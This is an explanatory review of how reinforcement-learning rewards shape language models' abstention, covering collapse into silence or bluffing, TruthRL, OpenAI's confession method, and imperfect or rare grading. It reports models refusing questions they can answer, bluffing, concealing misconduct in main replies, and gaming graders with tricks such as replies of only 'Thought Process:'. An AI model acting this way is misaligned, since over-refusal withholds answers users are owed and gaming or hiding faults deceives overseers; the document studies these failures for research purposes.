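Once a model has almost stopped answering, further training is unlikely to reverse this. If it answers 0.1% of the time and replies to each question eight times, fewer than 1% of questions get even one answer. On the rest, every reply scores zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing. Developers usually add a second penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which should pull it back towards answering, but this pull also weakens as the model goes silent. Che and colleagues prove that the pull of the reward and the pull of this penalty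 both contain the factor *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance that the model answers. The factor is 0.25 when *P* is one half but only 0.001 when *P* is 0.1%. As the model goes silent, its average score rises from well below zero towards zero, so a developer watching the score would think that training was going well.

The proof assumes that answering every question loses points on average, that the model decides whether to answer using a limited signal shared by all questions, and that abstaining is one of the replies it can choose in training. If the model could instead adjust its willingness to answer each question separately, it would come close to the right rule.

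### A race between guessing and improving

Bottman and Oblomkov offer a way to predict before training which way a model will go. Their theory covers any reward in which one reply earns a sure payment *b* and another earns *r* only if a checker confirms it. If attempts at the second reply succeed with probability *p*, each earns *pr* on average. Suppose that *k* of the *n* replies to a question take the sure payment. The average score is then [*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*]/*n*, and the sure reply beats it by

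(*n* − *k*)(*b* − *pr*)/*n*.

So training favours the attempt if *pr* is greater than *b* and the sure payment if it is smaller, whatever the mix of replies.

When a model can abstain, the sure payment is for saying "I don't know". Adding *L* to every score makes *b* equal to *L* and *r* equal to 1 + *L*, so comparing *pr* with *b* gives the familiar confidence threshold. A sensible adviser would apply this threshold to each question, whereas training may apply it to an average.

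To show why, Bottman and Oblomkov add up the effects of all the questions in a training step. Each question pushes the model towards answering or abstaining in proportion to *h*(1 − *h*)(*pr* − *b*), where *h* is the model's chance of answering that question and *p* is its chance of success on it. A question that the model sometimes answers and sometimes abstains on therefore has much more effect than one it always answers or always abstains on. They assume that each push carries over to other questions of the same kind by the same average amount. The sum then moves the model either towards answering all of them or towards abstaining on all of them, including those it always gets right.

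They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. When the model answered, it was right 70.1% of the time, so the average break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps at four penalties and tested it on 500 new problems. Before training, it abstained on 2% of those problems.

| Penalty | Compared with break-even | Confidence threshold | Runs | Abstained after training |
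|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | A quarter | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 times | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 times | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | Four times | 90% | 2 | At least 99% in both |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on all the problems it had solved in every one of eight attempts before training. At lower penalties, it still answered most problems on which its original success rate was below the threshold. It abstained somewhat selectively only at a penalty of 2.93, where it declined 11% of the problems it had originally solved in five or fewer of eight attempts and 1% of the others. Even at that penalty, it declined far fewer hard problems than its original success rates justified.

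The run at 2.93 also looks like an exception to the theory, since the penalty was above break-even and the model kept answering. Bottman and Oblomkov's explanation is that the model improved at mathematics quickly enough to make answering worthwhile again before it stopped answering. Within 40 steps, it was right on more than 75% of the training problems it answered, which was enough at that penalty. The runs at 9.38 needed 90% and reached only 77% and 80%. Accuracy rose by a similar amount in the runs that hardly abstained, so dropping hard problems doesn't fully explain the improvement.

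Better evidence for the race comes from logic puzzles, in which the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. It received a guaranteed reward for claiming that the conclusion followed, and a different reward for a valid demonstration that it didn't. Here, collapse means always bluffing rather than always abstaining. In a control version, a lottery rewarded demonstrations at random, at the model's original success rate, so the model gained nothing by improving. Bottman and Oblomkov compared nine pairs of runs in which attempting a demonstration initially earned less reward on average than bluffing. All nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine runs with a real checker, five stayed honest, two collapsed and two were undecided when training ended.

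A third task, judging whether computer programs are faulty, shows how training on one kind of question can distort answers to another. Calling a program correct earned a guaranteed reward, because passing tests can't prove that it is. Correct programs in the training set taught the model to say "correct", and it began saying this about faulty ones too. When the reward for reporting a fault was 1.25 times break-even, the share of faults that a 3-billion-parameter coding model spotted fell from 66% to almost zero, then recovered to 39% by the end of training. When that reward was three times as large, the model spotted 93% of faults, but it also called more than half of the correct programs faulty, up from 20% before training.

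In all seven combinations of model and task that Bottman and Oblomkov tried, no run ended in collapse if the average reward for an attempt was initially higher than the guaranteed reward. For abstention, this means a penalty below break-even. But the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, no run lasted more than 200 steps, and many of the results come from a single run. The abstention test used one model and six runs, with no lottery control. It shows that collapse can happen on ordinary school problems, but it doesn't measure how often collapse would happen with a large model and varied questions.

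### The same reward with opposite results

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion), on about 8,000 questions. One set of questions came from Indian medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added to the four options. The cells show the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

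| Reward for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Granite | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Average accuracy predicts these results quite well. Before training, 48% of Granite's answers were right, so it began to abstain heavily at a threshold of 50% and stopped answering altogether at 65%. Qwen3 was right on 71% of its answers, above every threshold in the table, and it never stopped answering altogether.

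Heavy abstention isn't always a mistake, though. With no reward for abstaining, Granite gave about 30 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is a net gain when errors and right answers count equally. With a reward of 0.3, abstaining on every question earned 0.30 points per question. The answers Granite gave with no reward would have earned about 0.32 under this scoring, so training rewarded them only slightly more than complete abstention.

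Qwen3 was only moderately selective. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, it gave 17 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. If it had abstained on the same number of questions at random, it would have lost about 24 right answers and avoided 10 wrong ones. So it had learnt something about which of its answers were likely to be wrong, but someone who dislikes a wrong answer as much as they value a right one would be no better off.

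Jha and colleagues' results on difficult mathematics problems are more surprising. Before training, Granite responded "I don't know" to 0.03% of these problems, even though it was instructed to answer only if certain. GRPO therefore had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite never abstained, getting 66% right and 34% wrong.

In another version, the researchers first gave Granite worked examples in which "I don't know" was the correct reply to every question it had previously got wrong. They then trained it with the same reward of −0.25 for abstaining. It got 9% of the problems right and 10% wrong, and abstained on 81%. Its average reward was −0.22 per problem, compared with 0.32 for the first version. Answering most of these problems would have earned more than abstaining, but the model that began training in the habit of abstaining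 didn't learn to answer them. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the worked examples, after which "I don't know" made up about 60% of the model's replies.

Training on examples with a random 30% of answers replaced with "I don't know" did less damage. With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the model then gave 28 fewer wrong answers and 11 fewer right ones per 100 problems than before any training. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so chance could explain differences of several points, but not the difference between 0% and 81%.

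### TruthRL

The best evidence that a simple reward can work comes from *TruthRL*, by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they also trained each model with a reward that gave −1 for abstaining too. They tested all of the models on four sets of factual questions, with and without documents to consult. The cells again show the average percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

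| Model | Before training | Abstaining scored as an error | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, no documents | 23 / 61 / 16 | 29 / 71 / 1 | 19 / 13 / 69 |
| Qwen2.5, documents | 39 / 47 / 15 | 48 / 50 / 2 | 38 / 15 / 48 |
| Llama 3.1, no documents | 32 / 53 / 15 | 37 / 63 / 0 | 31 / 21 / 49 |
| Llama 3.1, documents | 38 / 54 / 8 | 52 / 48 / 0 | 44 / 19 / 37 |

Abstention almost disappeared when it scored the same as an error. TruthRL's reward made it common without removing many right answers. Llama, answering without documents, gave about 43 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions under TruthRL's reward than under the other one, and 6 fewer right answers. Its abstentions were far more selective than Qwen3's on the medical questions.

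Wei and colleagues trace this to the way GRPO compares replies. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above average and become more common. If it also contains a right answer, the reward tends to favour answering. During training, abstention rose in the first kind of group and fell in the second, so the model was learning to abstain more on some questions and less on others.

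Llama still guessed too often on the hardest set, MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. Without documents, it got 8% right and 16% wrong and abstained on the rest. Under this reward, it should have answered only when at least 50% sure, but just a third of its answers were right.

### Silence on questions the model can answer

Che and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on trivia questions. They mixed easy questions with hard ones so that answering everything lost points on average. They also tracked how the models responded to 500 easy questions kept out of training.

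With the smaller model, the typical chance of answering one of these easy questions fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers made the model answer, it was right 94–97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In matched runs, they removed only the effect of the reward on the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. This is direct evidence that caution about hard questions can spread to easy ones.

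Bottman and Oblomkov found something similar in the models that learnt to bluff on logic puzzles. Even after a model had collapsed into giving the same verdict on all the puzzles, a simple classifier fitted to its internal activity before training could still tell apart those with different correct verdicts. In both studies, the reward changed what the models reported much more than what they could work out.

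The larger model in Che and colleagues' experiment collapsed just as fast, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. By the end it answered the typical easy question almost every time, but its average chance of answering an easy question was only 65% because it still rarely answered many of them. There was only one such run. If late recovery is common, experiments that stop after 100 steps will make collapse look more permanent than it is, although few developers would pay for thousands of training steps while a model answers almost nothing.

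The set-up also made a collapse easier, because the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first word, before it could work on the question. Che and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test refusals in the model's own words.

They also describe how standard GRPO can distort the penalty for wrong answers. It divides each reply's advantage over the average by the spread of scores for that question. Suppose one reply in eight is an answer and the other seven are abstentions. After the division, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Once answers are rare, the model therefore trains as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 50%, whatever the developer chose. If she chose a penalty of 4.5, for a threshold of 82%, the model learns to guess when its chance of being right is between 50% and 82%, though it should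 abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov left out the division.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Right / abstain / wrong | Model (parameters) | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottman and Oblomkov | 1 / 0 / −0.59 to −9.38 | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | School mathematics | Abstains on 1–6% at three penalties, and on 99% or more at the highest |
| Jha and colleagues | 1 / −0.5 to 0.3 / −1 | Granite (2 billion), Qwen3 (4 billion) | Medical exam questions | Granite goes from 0% to 100% abstention, Qwen3 from 0% to 41% |
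| Jha and colleagues | 1 / −0.25 / −1 | Granite (2 billion) | Difficult mathematics | Abstains on 0% or 81%, depending on earlier training |
| Wei and colleagues | 1 / 0 / −1 | Qwen2.5 (7 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Factual questions | Abstains on 37–69% and keeps most right answers |
| Che and colleagues | 1 / 0 / a penalty that makes answering everything a loss | Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion) | Trivia | Nearly silent within ten steps, with a late recovery in the larger model |

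Differences in how the penalty for wrong answers compares with the model's accuracy explain much of the disagreement, including the results on school mathematics, medical questions and trivia. They don't explain the TruthRL results. Both of Wei and colleagues' models gave more wrong answers than right ones before training, so a penalty of 1 should have pushed them towards abstaining.

Che and colleagues suggest that the questions used to train TruthRL may have been easier, so that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. They also suggest that a rising score in a short training run can be a sign of collapse. The second suggestion fits poorly with the results, since Llama without documents got 32% of questions right before training and 31% after.

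Perhaps these models could already distinguish the questions they could answer from those they couldn't. Before training, Wei and colleagues had Llama answer each question many times and took the most common reply. This reduced errors and increased both right answers and abstentions, so the model's replies already contained useful information about which questions it could answer. Llama also abstained often enough for training to reinforce abstention, unlike Granite on difficult mathematics. Larger models may have an advantage in both respects, but the 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering trivia questions, so size alone doesn't prevent this failure, at least at this scale.

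### Preventing collapse

If a penalty is too high for the model's current accuracy, Bottman and Oblomkov recommend training under a more generous reward, with a lower penalty, until the model improves, then moving to the stricter one. On their harder logic puzzles, models trained this way ended 78–82% honest in three runs, compared with 20–47% for models trained on the stricter reward from the start.

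They didn't try this on abstention, where it has a limit. After training under a mild penalty, the model in the school mathematics test was right on about 79% of its answers. By the same rule, the developer could safely raise the penalty to 0.79/0.21, or about 3.8. For a hospital's threshold of 90%, she needs a penalty of 9, and the rule doesn't guarantee that she can get there safely unless the model is already right 90% of the time.

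Other methods adjust the reward during training. Bottman and Oblomkov describe one that keeps the credit for abstaining at a fixed multiple of the model's current success rate, and Arora, Liu and colleagues use it as a comparison. Another, KARL, lets the model explore before teaching it when to abstain, because its designers found that a fixed three-way reward made early over-abstention permanent. Labelling questions as answerable or unanswerable, as in Abstain-R1, also trains the model to respond differently to different questions, but someone has to supply the labels.

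Che and colleagues prefer to leave abstaining out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer applies the threshold for abstaining only once the model is in use. Training therefore can't teach the model to abstain on every question. The reward resembles the one in RLCR, but a right answer counts for twice as much as the accuracy of the reported confidence. Under RLCR's equal weights, a model's reward barely rises when it improves slightly on questions it nearly always gets wrong. The extra weight increases the reward for that improvement.

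With the smaller model, the share of questions on which confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with the larger model, the two figures ended at 98% and 94%. These results are much better than silence, but the researchers calculated confidence from the model's internal activity rather than asking the model to state it. The RLCR experiments showed that stated confidence is often too high or too coarse to filter out errors, so this method may work less well for a developer who has to rely on what the model says.

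### Confessions

OpenAI has taken the separation further and applied it to a much larger model. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. The model first replies to the user as usual, then produces a second output, the confession, which training rewards for honesty alone. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI used the method on GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's leading models in 2025. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* lists hallucinations among the faults a confession should report.

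A confession doesn't reduce the reward for the original reply. Willison (2026) quotes four of the researchers, who compare it to an anonymous tip line on which a culprit can turn himself in, collect a reward and keep the proceeds of the crime. A model with a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly can guess, keep the expected 0.2 points, and earn the full reward for confessing that it guessed. If confessing cancelled those points, the model would have a reason to hide the guess.

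A regulator can't offer a scientist the same terms. Even if she promises not to cut his fee for admitting that he guessed, she can't promise to think as well of him as before. In Backus and Little's model, experts bluff only to avoid that loss of reputation. A developer chooses both of an AI system's rewards and can keep them separate.

The method also avoids teaching the model to stop answering, because the model can both answer and confess that it guessed. But it doesn't teach the model to guess less, since a bluff in the main reply still earns the same reward. The user benefits only if the developer shows him the confession, so that he knows the answer is a guess, or uses it to withhold the answer.

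Training made the model's reports about itself more honest in tests covering hallucination, ignored instructions, hidden aims and exploited loopholes. The model often confessed to misconduct that its main answer had concealed. These tests mostly concern things the model did. A grader can check a confession by comparing the reply with the user's instructions, but it is harder to find out whether the model believed a wrong answer when it gave it. A model that believes a false date has nothing to confess, so a user who relied on confessions would still miss errors caused by overconfidence.

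The researchers argue that a model is less likely to cheat on the reward for confessing than on the ordinary reward, and they hypothesise that it will learn to be as honest as possible. That hypothesis depends on a grader that can recognise an honest confession. If a confident denial sometimes passes as honest, training will reinforce denials, just as ordinary training reinforces lucky guesses.

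## What happens when checks are rare, late or mistaken

The confidence thresholds worked out earlier assume that someone checks every answer promptly and correctly. A regulator can seldom do this. She may be able to afford follow-up studies on only one claim in ten, her reviewers may mistake a confident error for a sound finding, and a chemical's health effects may take decades to appear.

### Answers that nobody checks

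Suppose the regulator checks a randomly chosen share *q* of answers. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* and abstaining earns 0. If an unchecked answer earns nothing, an answer with a chance *p* of being right is worth

*q*[*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*]

on average. The share *q* multiplies the whole expression, so it can't change the sign. The adviser should still answer only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*), even if she checks one answer in a hundred.

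Now suppose she gives unchecked answers the benefit of the doubt and credits them as right. An answer is then worth

(1 − *q*) + *q*[*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*] = 1 − *q*(1 − *p*)(1 + *L*),

and abstaining pays only if *q*(1 − *p*)(1 + *L*) is more than 1. For the scientist whose guess of "harmful" has a 60% chance of being right, a penalty of 3 makes this 1.6*q*. He will admit ignorance only if she checks more than 62.5% of answers.

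She could also count unchecked answers as wrong. The table shows how sure an adviser must be for answering to score better on average than admitting ignorance, when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3.

| Share of answers checked | Unchecked answers earn nothing | Unchecked answers count as right | Unchecked answers count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 75% | 69% | 94% |
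| 50% | 75% | 50% | Answering never pays |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | Answering never pays |

An unchecked answer should earn what abstaining earns. When abstaining earns credit, it is easy to make the mistake of giving unchecked answers nothing. If abstaining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, this treats an unchecked answer as wrong, and the regulator should give it 0.75 instead. An employer who pays a consultant in full unless someone proves him wrong makes the opposite mistake, treating unchecked answers as correct. The employer can correct for this with a larger penalty for wrong answers, but if he checks only one answer in ten, he needs a penalty of 39 to keep the threshold at 75%.

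Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities, still work when checking is unlikely, because a lower chance of checking multiplies every expected score by the same number and so doesn't change which report is best. A funder could ask experts how likely each of ten studies is to replicate and then repeat only one of them.

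Rare checks weaken the incentive to be honest if the adviser can gain something besides points by bluffing, such as reputation. If the regulator expects honesty, a bluff gains the scientist an average of 0.40 in reputation when she checks it, as calculated earlier, and 0.67 when she doesn't. If he again gives points and reputation equal weight, a penalty of 3 keeps him honest only if she checks more than 77% of answers. If she checks 10%, the penalty has to exceed 17.5.

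When Bottman and Oblomkov trained models on logic puzzles, some collapsed into bluffing if one verdict earned credit by default, without proof. When the researchers rewarded only verdicts with a valid proof, the models stayed 90–99.5% honest throughout training. That remedy doesn't suit judging computer programs, because the verdict "correct" can't be proved there. A model would earn nothing for that verdict and so would have no reason to give it.

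### Graders that make mistakes

Crediting unchecked answers as right has the same effect as using a careless grader. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and also a share *f* of the wrong ones. An answer then passes with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and the adviser should give it if this is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which means that

*p* > [*L* − *f*(1 + *L*)] / [(1 + *L*)(1 − *f*)].

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the confidence an adviser needs before answering falls from 75% to about 69% if the grader marks a fifth of wrong answers as correct, and to 50% if it marks half of them as correct. If it marks three-quarters as correct, even an adviser with no idea should answer.

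Graders also reject right answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model both errors together. If the grader rejects a share *g* of right answers, an answer passes with probability

*f* + (1 − *f* − *g*)*p*.

As long as *f* and *g* add up to less than 1, the answer most likely to be right is still the one most likely to pass. Random mistakes therefore don't change which answer an adviser should give, but they affect whether he should answer at all, because the value of abstaining stays fixed.

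*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic graders. The table lists three pairs of error rates from the survey and adds the confidence thresholds these rates would produce. The first two graders marked answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and the third marked answers that included artificial errors.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Threshold with *L* = 1 | Threshold with *L* = 3 |
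|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect grader | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| A program that follows fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% | 56% | 84% |
| A language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 33% | 82% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model built to score mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 82% | Answering never pays |

At a penalty of 1, the language model's leniency encourages guessing. At a penalty of 3, the same grader makes an adviser too cautious, because he loses 3 points for each right answer it rejects. A developer who raises the penalty to stop bluffing may make her model abstain too often if the grader often rejects right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based programs recognise only 35–58% of right answers to general science questions. With a penalty of 3, a model marked by such a program would score higher on average by declining even questions it is certain to answer correctly.

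A developer who has measured how often a grader accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones can adjust the penalty. To get a threshold of 75% from a grader that accepts a fifth of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, she needs a penalty of 4 instead of 3. But these error rates may change with the questions and the model. In one study in the survey, the share of wrong answers that a grader caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger.

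### Errors that look right

Graders accept some wrong answers far more readily than others, which an average error rate hides. Suppose a grader accepts polished errors 95% of the time and obvious ones 5% of the time, and the penalty is 3 points. An adviser who knows nothing can write a polished answer that is certainly wrong and earn 0.80 points on average. A plain answer with a 90% chance of being right earns an average of only 0.62 points if any error in it would be obvious. Because the penalty applies only when the grader notices an error, it pushes advisers towards errors the grader is likely to miss.

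Training makes a grader's mistakes worse because it makes any answer that passes more common, including those passed by mistake. A mistake that is rare at first adds little to the grader's average error rate, so a developer who audits the grader before training may think it is safe. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can learn to trigger a mistake matters more than how often the grader makes it.

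Random grading mistakes can do little harm, but the effect seems to depend on the model. Lv and colleagues, whose experiment is in the survey, reversed the reward on 40% of training questions, and a Qwen2.5 model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when they reversed none. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%. The Qwen result may make noisy grading look safer than it is, because a related Qwen model gained 21.4 points on the same test from completely random rewards, and some researchers suspect that it had already seen the problems.

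Mistakes that a model can exploit do much more damage. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a language-model grader that tended to accept replies with openings that sound like reasoning, and by the end 94% of the model's replies consisted of the words "Thought Process:". When Li, Wu and Liu trained against a yes-or-no grader, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty replies.

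The developer may not notice, because average reward can rise while correctness falls, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows. To detect this, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) repeatedly sampled 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o mark the replies as well. The rule-based grader's marks stayed in line with GPT-4o's. According to Gupta and Joshi, the marks from a language model specially trained for grading diverged from GPT-4o's after about 450 steps.

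Better graders help but can still be fooled. Li, Wu and Liu retrained their grader on the tricks they had found, which prevented all eight collapses caused by wrongly accepted answers. When they searched again, they found new tricks that the retrained graders accepted 9–31% of the time. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests a grader that accepts exactly one wrong answer to each of 64 questions, and varies how many questions have the same accepted wrong answer. The error rate stays constant, but repeating a wrong answer across questions can either suppress or amplify cheating. The researchers advise auditors to look for wrong answers that the grader accepts and the model already gives to many questions.

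Accurate checks have to be quite frequent to stop a model from exploiting a bad grader. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. This prevented collapse when they did it on every second step, but not on every tenth. That is roughly what one would expect, because a trick that fails one time in ten still earns 0.9 points on average, more than a model earns by getting 86% of its answers right. A trick that fails half the time earns only 0.5. Even with the perfect grader on every second step, the model kept producing the trick.

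These experiments rewarded right answers and gave no extra credit for abstaining. They don't measure how a fallible grader changes a model's willingness to say "I don't know", though a model that can reliably trick the grader would gain nothing by saying it.

### Answers that come too late

If a study of the chemical will take twenty years, the regulator can promise to score the scientist once the results are in. In theory, the delay shrinks every score in the same proportion, as a low chance of checking does, so honesty still gives the highest expected score. But a scientist who discounts the future by 5% a year will value a point in twenty years at 0.36 points today, while a bluff helps his reputation immediately.

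With a penalty of 3, his guess loses 0.60 points on average, a loss he values at about 0.22 today. An unchecked bluff adds 0.67 to his reputation at once, so he bluffs. If he values points and reputation as before, the penalty has to exceed 6.1 to deter him, compared with just over 2.5 when the check is immediate.

Some events also destroy the reward. In Lehmann's example, an adviser estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt next quarter, and the firm pays him after the quarter ends. If the firm goes bankrupt, he gets nothing, whatever he said. His pay therefore depends only on how his estimate scores if the firm survives, so he does best by reporting a 0% chance of bankruptcy. The same problem arises with forecasts of global catastrophes.

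Sometimes the outcome is never known. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson, 2013) mentions sales forecasts for a product that the company may never launch.

### Comparing advisers with one another

If several advisers have looked at the same evidence, the decision-maker can score each against the others. The simplest method rewards them for giving the same answer, but this discourages advisers from reporting anything the others don't know. Lehmann imagines people labelling a picture of an Iberian lynx. Someone who recognises the species does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the others will probably write "lynx".

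Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, tries to avoid this by rewarding an adviser for how well his report predicts someone else's. Lehmann's example is a journal that receives 20% good papers and 80% bad ones. A reviewer likes a good paper 40% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, so reviewers like 16% of papers overall. If one reviewer likes a paper, the chance that it is good rises to 50%, and the chance that another reviewer will like it rises to

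0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

If she dislikes it, the chance that the other will like it is one in seven, or 0.14.

The editor asks each reviewer only for a verdict. He treats "publish" as a forecast of a 25% chance that another reviewer will say "publish", and "reject" as a forecast of a 14% chance. He then deducts the squared gap between the forecast and the other reviewer's verdict, counting "publish" as 1 and "reject" as 0. The table shows how many points a reviewer loses on average.

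| Her opinion and report | If the other reviewer is honest | If the other reviewer always says "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the paper, says "publish" | 0.188 | 0.063 |
| Likes the paper, says "reject" | 0.199 | 0.020 |
| Dislikes the paper, says "reject" | 0.122 | 0.020 |
| Dislikes the paper, says "publish" | 0.134 | 0.063 |

A reviewer does best to be honest if the other reviewer is honest, and the editor never has to find out which papers are good. But honesty gains her only about 0.01 points. When both reviewers are honest, each loses an average of 0.13 points per paper, compared with 0.02 when both reject everything without reading it. If both reject everything, neither can gain by being honest alone, and the editor learns nothing. Advisers who are allowed to abstain could likewise all agree to say "I don't know".

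Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which Alice Gao and her co-authors had online workers play a simple peer-prediction game many times. The workers soon settled on uninformative reports that paid more, while workers on a flat fee were more truthful. However, the repetition made coordination easy, and honesty took no effort, which favoured the flat fee.

Other trials went better. Carvalho and colleagues found that rewarding reviewers for agreement made their reviews more accurate than ordinary peer review. Their theory assumes that the reviewers start with the same beliefs and can't communicate. In a trial with 1,284 people, Karger and colleagues rewarded some participants for predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. These participants were significantly more accurate than people who were just asked for their opinion. They were slightly less accurate than people scored on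 the real outcomes, but that difference could be due to chance. The rewarded participants may have trusted the superforecasters' forecasts as a good substitute for the truth, and they might not trust a team no better than themselves in the same way.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet for science, policy or business. Participants often don't understand how the methods work, and many experiments simply told them that honesty would pay best.

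Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who grade one another's work, with teaching assistants who can regrade some of it. They compare a large set of peer-prediction schemes with a simple rule that sometimes rewards a student for agreeing with the assistant's grade and otherwise gives her a reward that doesn't depend on what she reported. The simple rule gives stronger incentives than the peer-prediction schemes and needs fewer checks. It also follows the principle for unchecked answers.

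### AI systems and questions that are hard to check

Developers already use agreement as a substitute for the truth, for example by having a model attempt a question many times and rewarding each attempt that matches the majority answer. This can work for a while. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong attempts rarely matched a wrong majority and so rightly earned nothing. In a longer run by other researchers, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. The model's attempts had come to agree with one another more often than they were correct.

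Asking other models is only a partial solution, because they tend to make the same mistakes. One study in the survey found that nine leading models used as graders were together worth only about two independent votes. A little outside checking helps more. Supplying correct answers for 20% of the training problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. A regulator should still check human advisers at random, or at least unpredictably, because an adviser who can guess which answers the regulator will check only needs to be honest about those.

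Delay affects models differently from people. Training gives a model no reason to prefer early points to late ones, but a developer can't train on an outcome that hasn't happened yet, and she will have replaced the model long before a twenty-year study ends. She has to train it on questions with quick answers and hope that its caution carries over to questions with slow ones. The calibration experiments described earlier suggest that it only partly does.

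Many answers can be checked only in part. A program can confirm that a paper cited by a model exists, but may not be able to tell whether the paper supports the claim. Such a program accepts every false claim that comes with a real reference, so for those claims *f* is 1 and no penalty will make the model abstain. The developer would do better to score the reference and the claim separately, and to give an unchecked claim the same score as leaving it out. If she then has experts check a random sample of these claims and deducts points for false ones, the model has an incentive to omit those it is unsure of, even if the sample is small.
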